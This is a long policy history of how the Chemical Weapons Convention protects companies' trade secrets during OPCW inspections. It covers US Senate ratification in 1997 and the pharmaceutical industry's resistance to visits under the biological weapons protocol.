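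A document's class determines how carefully staff must handle it. They may see it only if they need it for their work, regardless of seniority. The OPCW records which staff members have had access to each confidential item, with the date and time. An employee normally needs permission from an authorised senior colleague to copy a highly protected document, and each copy has its own number. Where practical, files on a plant carry a code instead of the plant's name.

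Paragraph 9 of the Confidentiality Annex requires every employee to sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. BIS says the ban on disclosure lasts for the same period. But paragraph 7 separately bars former staff from disclosing confidential information, with no end date. The difference could matter in court, because the OPCW's policy recommends checking the individual agreement for possible use in legal action. Five years is short for a trade secret, given that an American patent then lasted 17 years.

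### A reactor temperature and a yearly production figure

The plant that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has several kinds of secret. Suppose one is the reactor temperature that gives it an unusually good yield, and the company has taped over the temperature gauge.

An inspector may ask for a reactor's temperature only if it is needed to check compliance, and the company's escorts can ask why it is needed. If the inspector wants to know whether the reactor could be used to make mustard gas, the company might be able to show what the reactor is made of instead, point out that it lacks the necessary containment, or offer a sample. The Host Team may then decide that the temperature is unnecessary.

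If the inspectors do need the number, the company can show it to them in a document that never leaves the plant. The OPCW's policy names "specific data related to technological processes and their parameters" among the information that a plant may keep on site. The Technical Secretariat then has no copy to classify or lose. An inspector who happens to see the number when it has nothing to do with compliance must not write it down or share it, even with the rest of the team, but might still remember it.

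The company cannot withhold its yearly production figure from the inspectors, because they have come largely to check it. By then, the company has already given the figure to BIS in its annual declaration, and the US government, which marks all such declarations "protected", has passed it on to the OPCW in The Hague. At the plant, the inspectors compare the figure with the company's records, and they can include any relevant discrepancy in their report.

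Other governments can also obtain the figure. Under paragraph 2 of the Confidentiality Annex, the Technical Secretariat routinely gives member states one another's annual declarations so they can check that everyone is complying. The treaty has 193 member states, so up to 192 foreign governments could hold a copy. Each must protect it according to the figure's confidentiality class, but the company has no practical way to check that they do.

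The process temperature is therefore much better protected than the production figure. That suits most manufacturers, because a competitor usually gains more from learning how to make a product than from learning last year's output. A small producer with one main customer might feel differently, because its yearly tonnage could reveal most of its business.

### American and British law

A company's information passes through its government before it reaches the OPCW, so it also needs protection under national law. The main American regulations are in Part 718 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which defines confidential business information very broadly, in 13 categories. These include prices, research data, any chemical structure, any plant design or operating method, and anything that identifies the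 type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or produces.

BIS automatically treats most of the detailed entries on the forms for listed chemicals as confidential. It does not do so for the form on unlisted chemicals, which requires much less information. To protect an entry on that form, a company must identify it in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would probably harm its competitive position.

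The Freedom of Information Act normally lets anyone request documents from the US government. Confidential business information that the government obtains under the treaty is exempt, unless officials decide that releasing it is in the national interest. They must tell the company before they release it, except where doing so would conflict with national security or law enforcement.

The company has less protection inside the government. BIS must give the information to a relevant congressional committee if its chairman or senior minority member asks in writing. It must also share the information with other federal agencies to enforce the 1998 act "or any other law". An environmental regulator may therefore be able to use what a company shows treaty inspectors to build a case against it.

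British law is simpler. Section 32 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to disclose information about a particular business that was obtained under the act or the treaty, as long as the business is still operating. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The exceptions include disclosure with the owner's consent, to carry out the treaty, in criminal proceedings or to protect national security.

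### What the industry asked for

The industry's clearest requests concern American law rather than the treaty. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that chemical companies wanted Congress to clarify the trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so that competitors could not obtain their treaty data. The 1998 act gave them this protection, subject to the national-interest exception.

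The companies also wanted a simple administrative process for settling claims over losses caused by the treaty. The office noted that the US government would have to accept this liability voluntarily. Congress accepted some liability, but through lawsuits rather than an administrative process. Section 103 of the act lets a company sue the United States in federal court over harm done by an OPCW inspector, and the government cannot defend itself by claiming sovereign immunity.

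The best-documented case in the treaty itself is the facility agreement, which Sweden proposed abolishing in 1991 and the industry strongly supported. The rule that lets a plant keep sensitive documents "under lock and key" closely resembles the locked container that a host company installed during the second American trial inspection. Companies very probably influenced that rule, though the trial's success doesn't show that they asked for it.

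Much of the rest may owe as much to militaries as to manufacturers, since both disliked showing foreigners around their sites. Managed access, for example, came from four governments after the British trials at military sites. The first sentence of the Confidentiality Annex applies to "both civil and military activities and facilities". Industry representatives advised the negotiators throughout, but the secrecy agreements, the classification system and the disputes commission are hard to attribute to them in particular.

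### Remedies for a leak

If a company believes an inspector has sold its catalyst recipe to a competitor, it cannot file a complaint with the OPCW itself. It has to convince its government to make the allegation. The Director-General must investigate any allegation from a member state, and must report on progress if the investigation takes more than three months.

The Director-General can discipline an inspector who still works for the OPCW. The penalties for a former inspector are mild: a written censure, a ban on working there again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those under the OPCW's savings fund. These are unlikely to deter a former inspector from selling the details of a valuable process.

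Inspectors also have immunity from prosecution for what they do in their work, and it can continue after they leave. The Director-General may waive it for a serious breach, but only after establishing who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. That decision may be open to appeal. A prosecution then requires a country whose courts have jurisdiction and whose prosecutors are willing to bring the case. If the former inspector lives in a country outside the treaty, the OPCW can do little more than encourage that country to act.

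Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The OPCW's policy leaves compensation to member states, so whether a company can recover its losses depends on which country it is in. Even an American company, which can sue its own government, would have to prove that an inspector leaked its secret and how much it lost as a result.

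A government unhappy with the Director-General's findings can go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. Its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, first try to mediate. If this fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can agree in advance to accept a binding decision, but the rules don't provide for this in a dispute between a state and the OPCW. This is a serious weakness, because a company's complaint about an inspector would normally lead to that kind of dispute.

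All these remedies depend on someone noticing the leak. Inspectors recruited from industry may go back to it, and one who joined a company laboratory might leak a secret just by suggesting that colleagues try a slightly higher temperature. The suggestion would look like ordinary expertise, and the inspector might have forgotten where the idea came from. Covering the gauge during the inspection protects against this kind of leak far better than punishing the inspector afterward.

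### Leaks since 1997

The best-known leaks from the OPCW have involved investigations of chemical attacks, not companies' trade secrets. In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders at Douma, the site of an alleged chemical attack in Syria, appeared on the website of a group critical of the OPCW's work. The Director-General opened an inquiry that July, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

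The inquiry concerned two former officials. Director-General Fernando Arias said they were "not whistle-blowers" and had breached their obligations when their view did not prevail, the Daily Herald reported. One of them, an engineer named Henderson, denied giving the document to the website, according to the Antiwar.com article *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), which took the officials' side. The case shows that a document can leak from the OPCW despite a determined effort to keep it inside, and that an organisation can use confidentiality rules against staff who publicly disagree with it.

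A member state caused another breach. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland analysed samples for the OPCW. *Denying the Obvious*, the blog Al-Bab's account of disputes over chemical attacks, reports that Russia secretly obtained the laboratory's report and that its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from it at a news conference. This is only one account, but the leak it describes is the danger chemical companies saw in sending samples abroad.

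Outsiders have also tried to get into the OPCW's networks and headquarters. In October 2018 the Dutch government said it had expelled four Russian intelligence officers that April for trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. Someone broke into the headquarters building in December 2021. The OPCW (2025) reported that staff faced many sophisticated cyberattacks in 2024, and that the building still needed €6 million of security improvements to meet United Nations minimum standards.

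Member states also mishandle confidential information. The OPCW counted 10 such incidents in 2024, down from 25 the year before, and attributes the improvement to training. It does not say what the information was, but some of it may well have come from companies, since governments routinely exchange industrial declarations.

The disputes commission seems never to have heard a real case. It first met in September 1997, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). The OPCW (2016) reported that members practised handling a dispute at the commission's eighteenth meeting. They were still working on mock cases eight years later, when Deputy Director-General Melono (2024) said in the *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that such exercises kept them familiar with the procedures "in the event of a dispute". The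 OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists no report on an actual dispute, but it leaves out many of the commission's documents.

The lack of known cases of inspectors stealing trade secrets is mildly encouraging. After almost 5,000 industry inspections, a pattern of blatant theft would probably have led at least one government to complain. But governments may prefer to settle such matters quietly, and the OPCW keeps its full investigation reports confidential. Companies may also have lost secrets without knowing it. The record is therefore only weak evidence that no inspector has ever passed on anything useful.

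The industry's relations with the OPCW appear to be good. Representatives of chemical companies and National Authorities held their eleventh annual meeting in October 2024, and the Indian Chemical Council shared that year's OPCW–The Hague Award. The OPCW has also reduced the burden on large factories that make several classes of chemical. Under a method introduced in 2014, the OPCW counts a factory's past inspections for other classes when its computer selects sites to inspect for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, so the same factory should be selected less often.

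Companies probably wouldn't cooperate in this way if they thought inspectors were stealing their confidential information. But this cooperation is weak evidence about small firms, which rarely attend meetings in The Hague.

### The cost to inspectors

Inspectors took samples on only 55 of 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024, or about 3 percent, according to the OPCW. The pandemic explains part of this, but the rate from 2015 to 2019 was only about 4 percent. The OPCW does not give reasons, but cost, short visits and the difficulty of transporting laboratory equipment may matter as much as the rules protecting companies' secrets.

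The restriction on what an analysis may show has a clearer drawback. The treaty also bans poisons that are on none of its lists, but an instrument that reports only listed chemicals will miss a new one. The poison used against Skripal was a Novichok nerve agent, and member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1 only after the attack. A factory that made it in 2018 could have passed a test limited to the schedules. The OPCW has since added more unlisted chemicals to its analytical database, but this helps inspectors only if the host lets them search for those chemicals.

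Leaving documents at the plant makes it harder for anyone else to check the inspectors' work. An analyst in The Hague cannot reread a flow diagram when new suspicions arise, or easily compare it with diagrams from other plants. The next inspection team can see it, but the company will have kept it in the meantime. Need-to-know rules may also make it harder for the Technical Secretariat to notice a suspicious pattern across several plants if few people can see all the files.

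Governments can also use confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, but its public reports name only seven. The eighth asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information, so it appears as "a State Party". This makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the treaty is working, though it does not necessarily weaken inspections, because other member states can find out more than the public can.

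The policy is meant to limit such abuse. A government may not use a claim of confidentiality to hide a violation, and it must still demonstrate compliance. But inspectors cannot always tell whether a cover hides a trade secret or a violation, and on a routine visit they have little time to find out. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industry inspections, although they asked for further information in declarations after 108 of them and found issues that needed more attention after 11. Most of the plants were very likely complying, but inspections that are better at correcting paperwork than at catching a careful cheat could produce the same result.

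The limits on samples and records contribute more to that weakness than the protection of companies' secrets does, because samples and records are the inspectors' best way to learn what a plant did before they came. Knowing a reactor's exact temperature would rarely help inspectors catch a cheating government, which would probably avoid a declared plant or clean it first.

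## The industry's campaign for ratification in the US Senate, 1996–1997

The confidentiality rules gave American chemical companies much of the protection they had wanted, but the United States could not join the treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate planned to vote in September 1996, but the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against it. Over the following months the CMA lobbied for a second attempt at ratification. Its main commercial argument was that American exporters would lose business if the United States stayed out of the treaty.

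### The penalty for staying out

Starting three years after the treaty takes effect, its members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other, under Part VII of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. During those first three years, a country that has not joined but wants to buy the chemicals must name the end users in a certificate and promise that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on to another country.

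According to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members also require certificates, and the Schedule 2 ban began on 28 April 2000. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members at all, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains, but these chemicals have almost no commercial market.

Without the ban on Schedule 2 trade, companies in a country that stayed out of the convention could have avoided inspections and still sold to everyone else. The ban removed most of that advantage. Suppose the plant that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year sold 15 tonnes to an ink maker in Germany. If the United States stayed out, the plant would avoid international inspections but lose that customer from 2000.

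If the Senate rejected the treaty, US chemical exporters would face its trade sanctions. More than 70 countries had ratified it, and it would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The White House described the sanctions as a way to put pressure on "rogue states", but they would apply to any country that stayed out. Senator Joseph Biden, the treaty's main defender on the Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that the United States had insisted on them under Presidents Reagan and Bush.

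### The CMA's estimate of lost trade

The CMA revised its estimate of the loss twice. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' transcript of a committee hearing on 15 April 1997. Helms, the committee's chairman, cited the March figure, and Webber did not dispute it.

| Date | CMA estimate per year | What it covered | Share of about $60 billion in chemical exports |
|---|---|---|---|
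| Autumn 1996 | $600 million | Exports | 1% |
| March 1997 | At most $227 million | Exports | 0.4% |
| April 1997 | $500–600 million | Exports and imports | Not comparable |

Webber said the association had reviewed government and industry data on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. The April figure was its estimate of all the trade that the ban would affect. The printed record doesn't break the figure down by chemical or country, so nobody can check the calculation from it.

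If the March and April figures are both right, more than half of the April total was imports, which are purchases by American companies, not sales. Losing a foreign supplier may raise a company's costs, but by much less than the value of the purchase if it can buy the chemical at home. The association's first figure had therefore overstated the threat to exports by a factor of more than two. Senator John Kerry overstated it much further at the hearing, saying that $600 billion was at stake, more than the whole American industry sold in a year.

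Helms also objected that a single pesticide, Amiton, accounted for more than half of the revised figure, and that most of it went to countries that had not ratified the treaty. The ban covers only trade between members and non-members, so it would not affect those sales if the United States stayed out. Joining could end them in 2000 unless the buyers joined too. Webber did not have the figures and promised an analysis, but the committee had not received one when it printed the record. Helms gave no source for his claim.

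Webber called the Schedule 2 losses the "tip of the iceberg". He was more worried that foreign customers would see American companies as unreliable suppliers, and that other governments would put up barriers to the rest of the industry's $61 billion in exports. He said Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with countries outside the convention, starting on 29 April. Helms asked whether Europeans would put up barriers against their own companies, since foreign owners controlled just under 30 percent of the CMA's members. Webber had no estimate of the losses beyond Schedule 2.

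Even the lowest estimate of lost exports, $227 million, may have been enough to justify the inspections. At an illustrative profit margin of 10 percent, that loss would cost companies about $23 million a year in profit. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections a year at American commercial plants. These would cost $2 million in total at $50,000 each, or $20 million at $500,000, the highest figure any witness gave. At the higher figure, the inspections would cost nearly as much as the lost profit, even before counting paperwork and the possible loss of trade secrets, which nobody had priced. The trade penalty therefore gave companies a reason to want ratification, but a weaker one than the claim of $600 million in lost exports suggested.

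### Webber's testimony

Six of the eight witnesses on 15 April opposed the treaty or had serious worries about its effects. Webber, who supported it, told the committee that the treaty was "not a threat to U.S. business" and that only about 200 facilities would face both reporting and inspection. He said the industry had made protecting confidential information its top priority and had succeeded.

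He brought the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, a letter signed by 41 executives, including himself. They concluded that the benefits of the treaty "far outweigh the costs". One signatory, the association's chairman, J. Lawrence Wilson, headed Rohm and Haas, the victim of the latex paint theft. Another came from Monsanto, the company behind the espionage test at Luling. Both companies had good reason to worry about industrial espionage, so their support is better evidence than a general statement from a trade association.

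Helms confronted Webber with a January 1989 remark by Will Carpenter, who had said many manufacturers accepted that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber replied that this was no longer the industry's position, because negotiators had still been working on the treaty in 1989. His answer was reasonable, since governments proposed managed access only in 1991. But Webber also claimed that inspectors would be personally liable for wrongful disclosures, overlooking their immunity.

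The questioning also revealed a commercial motive missing from Webber's prepared statement. Carpenter had once told the committee that an effective treaty could lead to looser export controls on the industry's products. Webber acknowledged that the CMA had joined a coalition supporting H.R. 361, a bill that would have reduced American export controls. He said the association did not want to end controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, and hoped only that a single international system might eventually develop under the treaty.

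### The companies that objected

Malcolm "Steve" Forbes, the magazine publisher, argued that large companies often welcome regulation because it makes it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. Kevin Kearns made a similar argument on behalf of the United States Business and Industrial Council, which represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies. He said a form might take only two and a half hours to fill in, but a small manufacturer could spend hundreds of hours finding out what to put on it, and a mistake could bring a $50,000 fine.

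The treaty would have been a poor way for large companies to burden smaller competitors, because the large companies had the heaviest duties under it, even though they could absorb these costs more easily. The administration expected routine inspections and detailed reports to affect about 140 companies, many of them CMA members. Around 1,800 others would only have to fill in a short form giving their range of production.

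Four companies gave the committee their own views, two through witnesses and two in letters:

| Company | Business | Likely routine duties | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixie Chemical | Specialty organic chemicals | Yearly form; inspection possible from the fourth year | Up to $50,000 per inspection |
| Sterling Chemicals | Chemicals | Probably a declaration, with inspection possible | $200,000–300,000 per inspection |
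| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock | Oil refining | None for refining | Up to $500,000 a year for three refineries |
| Spears Manufacturing | Plastic pipe fittings | None | No figure given |

Two of the four had largely misunderstood the treaty. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to report seven substances, including chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid, but none of them is organic or on the treaty's schedules. Wayne Spears, who employed 1,100 people, said he would not go ahead with a large expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain. His company used some chemicals but made none of the kinds the treaty covered, and Biden said it was "not even in the game" for routine inspections. A challenge inspection was still possible in theory, as it was anywhere in the country.

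Their confusion was partly the government's fault. Helms noted that the official estimate of affected facilities had fallen from more than 11,200 in 1993 to 6,300 in 1994, 3,000 in 1996 and finally 2,000. The administration explained that many plants fell below the thresholds and that new exemptions covered whole industries, such as plastics. Helms suspected it of lowering the estimate to win votes. Companies later filed far fewer declarations, which supports the administration's explanation.

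Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical raised the strongest objection. His company had about 200 employees and made no scheduled chemicals. He supported the treaty's aim and did not expect the form to be a great burden, but he considered the loss of trade secrets in an inspection "highly probable".

Johnson explained why a large manufacturer might worry less. A producer of a bulk chemical such as ethylene competes on plant size, location and the price of raw materials, because the process is often published or available under licence. Dixie made small batches of many products in shared equipment, using methods it had developed itself. Those methods were its main commercial advantage, and an inspector who watched one reactor might learn them.

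Dixie also had less to gain from the treaty. It made no Schedule 2 chemicals, so it would lose no sales to the trade ban if the Senate rejected the treaty. Unlike Monsanto and Dow, it had no famous name to protect. Even a small risk from inspections could therefore outweigh the treaty's benefits to the company. The national limit on inspections kept that risk small, and Biden compared Dixie's chances of being inspected to those of winning the lottery.

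The CMA's members were not entirely united. Webber seems to have counted Dixie as a member. Sterling's chief executive, Robert Roten, wrote to Helms that letting foreign inspectors see the company's process data was "not acceptable", although Sterling's J. Virgil Waggoner had signed the CMA's letter the day before. Roten supported a worldwide ban on chemical weapons and did not ask the Senate to reject the treaty. The two men may have disagreed, or Sterling may have wanted both ratification and better terms.

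### The small-business federation

Both sides wanted to claim the support of the National Federation of Independent Business, the best-known lobby for small companies. During an earlier Senate debate, opponents had said the federation was against the treaty. Dan Danner, one of its vice presidents, told the Wall Street Journal in February 1997 that this was "100% incorrect" and that the federation now believed its members were "not going to be impacted".

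*Business backs the CWC*, a paper by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, listed Danner's remark first among its endorsements. Danner had said only that the treaty did not affect his members, which is a reason to stay neutral rather than endorse it. Kearns made the same point less politely, observing that many NFIB members were luncheonettes and insurance agencies that had nothing to do with chemicals.

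The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses, supported ratification. Its support is much better evidence of what small chemical companies thought than Dixie's worries are, though an association's position can hide a good deal of disagreement among its members.

### Conditions on samples and leaks

The U.S. Senate (1997) approved ratification subject to 28 conditions. Under Condition 18, no sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. Clinton certified this to Congress (1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

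Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had warned the committee that samples could reveal what a plant made and how. In a government trial at one chemical plant, analysts tested soil and water from outside the buildings and identified the product and some details of the process, including intermediate chemicals. At another plant, they could detect a batch three weeks after production had ended. The host can restrict and watch an analysis at the plant, but not one in a foreign laboratory, where someone could secretly run more tests on the same sample.

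Condition 18 required samples to stay in the country. For a company like Dixie, the treaty already gave the government the right to keep them there, and the condition committed it to doing so. Schedule 2 plants and any site facing a challenge inspection gained more, because the treaty gave the government no such right over their samples.

The condition could not stop an inspector from spying. Bailey warned that an inspector could collect air in a device disguised as a ballpoint pen, or recover traces from the instrument after it was cleaned. A company could buy and keep the instrument's contaminated parts for about $15,000 per inspection. The condition also weakens verification, because foreign laboratories cannot independently confirm a suspicious result from an American plant. Other governments could demand the same exception.

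Condition 16 gave American companies far more leverage against leaks than the treaty itself did. If the president finds persuasive evidence that an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed an American company's secrets and caused it a financial loss, the president must notify Congress. The OPCW's Director-General then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW until the Director-General waives the immunity or the company is satisfied.

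Another condition requires the president to certify every year that the treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming American chemical, biotechnology and drug companies. The Commerce Department was still asking companies about this for 2018, according to FreightWaves' *BIS eyes Chemical Weapons Convention's impact*. Condition 7 was less favorable to the industry. It committed the president to defending the Australia Group's existing export controls, which left little hope that the treaty would soon loosen them.

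Opponents also raised constitutional objections, which the administration met by agreeing that inspectors would need a warrant if a company refused them entry.

### How much the industry's support mattered

On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. The day before, *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore 1997) had put the chances of approval at no better than even. Moore, who worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and opposed the treaty, thought the outcome depended on Lott and 10 or 12 undecided senators, mostly conservative Republicans.

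The industry's support cannot explain why these senators changed their minds, because the CMA had supported the treaty just as firmly in September 1996, when the administration had to withdraw it. By April 1997, however, the administration and the Senate had negotiated the conditions, and Clinton had agreed to a reorganisation of the State Department that Helms had long wanted. Dole endorsed the treaty the day before the vote. The treaty was also due to take effect on 29 April, and further delay would have left the United States outside it on that date.

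Moore listed six reasons that undecided senators gave for leaning towards the treaty, such as their voters' indifference and the fear of seeming to favour poison gas. The wishes of chemical companies were not among them. Moore wanted the treaty to fail and may have had little interest in publicising its business support. But Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican who listened closely to both sides, also said at the hearing that commerce mattered far less to his vote than national security.

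The industry probably helped the treaty most by not opposing it. Its support made it difficult for Helms to argue that inspections would ruin American chemical companies, since the companies most likely to be inspected disagreed. He had to rely on a pipe manufacturer, an oil refiner and a few worried chemical producers. If the CMA had joined them, it would have needed to change only eight votes to defeat the treaty. The industry had helped keep the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, and with so many senators undecided in April 1997, it could very plausibly have helped block this treaty too.

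## Drug and biotechnology companies and the biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association for large American drug makers, also wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. So did the Biotechnology Industry Organization, according to a White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists published as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Most medicines are made by chemical synthesis, so the treaty covered many drug plants. Yet in the late 1990s both associations opposed routine visits to their members under a similar agreement on biological weapons.

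The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but has no inspections. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would require countries to declare certain sites and admit visitors to them. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text in March 2001. The United States rejected it on 25 July, which ended the effort because the talks worked by consensus.

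### What the protocol would have asked of companies

The draft combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Dando and Whitby (2025) call this the "traditional approach", because earlier agreements such as the chemical treaty had used it. *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* (1998), a University of Bradford briefing paper by Malcolm Dando, explained what the draft would mean for companies.

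The main candidates to be declared were vaccine plants, high-security laboratories and sites working with listed germs. Drug makers might also have to declare large fermenters, which are tanks for growing microorganisms, but negotiators had not agreed on the minimum size. The draft exempted fermenters that made only food, drink, soap or similar goods. Many of the technical questions on the declaration form needed only a yes, a no or a size range.

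Surveys, mostly in developed countries, suggested that each country would declare tens of sites. Dando estimated 1,600 to 3,200 sites worldwide. The new inspection body might make 100 visits a year, about 30 of them to biological defence sites and former weapons facilities. If it spread the other 70 evenly, a declared site would receive a visit once every 23 to 46 years.

A random visit would last at most 48 hours and involve no more than six visitors, who would be escorted throughout. The company could cover equipment and put away papers, as under the chemical treaty. Visitors could have samples only if the company offered them, and company staff would collect them.

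### PhRMA's objections and conditions

PhRMA set out its position in August 2000 in a joint article with the Federation of American Scientists. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) reported that both groups favoured annual declarations and challenge investigations. They disagreed about visits that did not follow an accusation. The Federation supported these visits, but PhRMA did not think their value justified the risk to trade secrets and reputations.

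The following month, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives invited PhRMA to testify, but PhRMA declined. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department summarised PhRMA's public position instead (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001).

| Kind of visit | What would lead to it | PhRMA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Random or "transparency" visit | Random choice among declared sites | Opposed |
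| Clarification visit | A question about a declaration | Opposed |
| Educational visit | An invitation | Accepted if purely voluntary |
| Challenge investigation | A member state's accusation | Accepted if several countries approved it first |

The condition on challenge investigations was known as a "green light" rule. American negotiators proposed that inspectors could set out only after a majority of the members voting had approved the investigation. This reversed the chemical treaty's rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it.

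PhRMA also wanted several protections in American law, and the federation supported it on these:

- the site's managers, not government officials, would decide what visitors could see;
- a company and the government would both approve a declaration before it went abroad;
- companies could comment on proposed inspectors;
- everyone taking part in a visit would be bound by a confidentiality agreement based on normal industry terms.

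The first of these would have given drug companies more control than chemical companies, which must leave that decision to the government's Host Team.

The industry had opposed clarification visits since at least 1998. On 24 July that year the presidents of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute wrote to senior officials asking them to withdraw an American paper that proposed such visits. Lisa Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, wrote that industry representatives called a clarification visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection", which would bring the same bad press as a challenge inspection but require less evidence. Some proposals would have made companies declare their exact number of fermenters, but an industry source said nobody could guarantee that figure on a given day. An honest mistake could then bring inspectors to the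 plant.

The companies wanted a country that suspected a violation to present its evidence to a tribunal without the suspect's knowledge. If the tribunal agreed, inspectors would arrive within hours. Industry officials thought visits scheduled well in advance were useless, since a plant violating the treaty could flush its equipment with bleach before inspectors arrived.

The administration had told companies in the spring that it was offering clarification visits to defeat proposals for random ones. The associations pointed out that the paper did not state this aim, and they feared ending up with both kinds of visit. Tóth's 2001 text did include both.

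PhRMA's acceptance of challenge investigations is only weak evidence that its members were willing to be inspected. An investigation would be more intrusive and embarrassing than a visit, but an ordinary American drug company was very unlikely to face one. PhRMA opposed visits, which its members were more likely to receive.

### European companies

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg wrote in *Allergic Reaction* (2001), an article for the Arms Control Association, that European drug and biotechnology companies helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol. She added that many of these companies belonged to the same multinationals as American companies. But Rosenberg campaigned for the protocol and co-wrote the joint article with PhRMA, and she did not name any of the companies.

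Other evidence shows that European companies were consulted, but it doesn't show what they concluded. Britain, which then held the EU presidency, arranged a meeting for them in Brussels in early May 1998, and the European Federation of Biotechnology held another in Vienna later that month. At the Brussels meeting, Austria and Britain told companies that a typical EU country would probably declare tens of sites rather than hundreds. Dando reported that some governments had kept their companies informed, while in other countries the industry understood the likely effects less well.

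One of the people who wrote for PhRMA worked for the American arm of Glaxo Wellcome, a British company. A multinational could therefore cooperate with the British government while its American staff helped PhRMA oppose visits in Washington. Rosenberg thought American companies would also have complied if their own government had asked them to, which is plausible, though nobody tested it. If she was right, the British and American industries differed more because of their governments than because of their trade secrets, which must have been much the same.

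### Why drug companies saw less benefit in inspections

Majak told the subcommittee that a chemical company's secrets often lie in a catalyst or a production technique, which it can withhold from inspectors fairly easily. A biotechnology company's main secret may be the genes of a living organism, and anyone who obtained a sample could grow more of it. A 1999 American law on participation in the talks recognised that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

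This was a good argument against sampling, but the draft did not let visitors take samples without the company's consent, so they would have had to steal the organism. Suppose a strain is worth $1 billion, the plant is visited every 30 years, and each visit carries a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of losing the strain. The average loss would be about $33,000 a year, which a large drug maker would hardly notice. A small company with a single valuable strain might still refuse, because one theft could ruin it.

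Visitors might also learn confidential information without taking a sample. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, later argued that a plant's overall capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could show what made it efficient. A company would have to hide many innocent-looking details and still could not be sure what an expert had inferred. The same is true of a chemical plant, as the test at Luling had shown. But Majak thought more of the information in a biological plant was confidential, because less of it had been published.

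Inspections were also less able to clear a biological plant of suspicion than a chemical one. Inspectors at chemical plants compare raw materials with output, but this does not work with microorganisms, because they multiply. Dangerous germs also occur in nature, so a positive test may have an innocent explanation. A negative test means little if the plant can be sterilised within hours. A clean result from a vaccine plant would therefore have done less to win public trust, which Winzoski thought was the benefit chemical companies wanted from inspections.

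Supporters of visits expected them to make a weapons programme harder to hide, not to find a weapon. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a lawful plant. The possibility of a visit would push it to a secret site, where any sign of activity would look suspicious. Mahley made a similar point in 2000, when he told the House subcommittee that people with a cover story tend to contradict themselves when visitors ask questions. These arguments gave governments reasons to want visits, but they gave innocent companies little reason to want them.

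Drug companies also had less need to improve their reputations. Chemical manufacturers were associated with Agent Orange and Bhopal, while the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, praised the drug companies' "unassailably positive role" even as he complained of their absence. A company known for curing disease had little to gain in reputation from a visit by weapons inspectors, which could raise awkward questions. However, Majak suggested that a protocol could help confirm a company's innocence after a suspicious outbreak of disease.

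The early experience of chemical companies suggests that the fear of bad publicity was exaggerated. The General Accounting Office visited seven American companies that had been inspected under the chemical treaty. None reported bad publicity, one had wanted to publicise its inspection, and all seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. They reported costs ranging from about $6,000 to $107,000. However, the sample was small, and these plants did not have living organisms to protect.

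The protocol also had no equivalent of the chemical treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Rosenberg noted that the chairman's text contained only export guidelines, which each government could apply as it chose. An American drug company therefore had no foreign sales to lose if the United States stayed out. The chemical treaty would have taken effect without the United States, but an American refusal would stop the protocol from taking effect, so American companies did not risk being left outside it.

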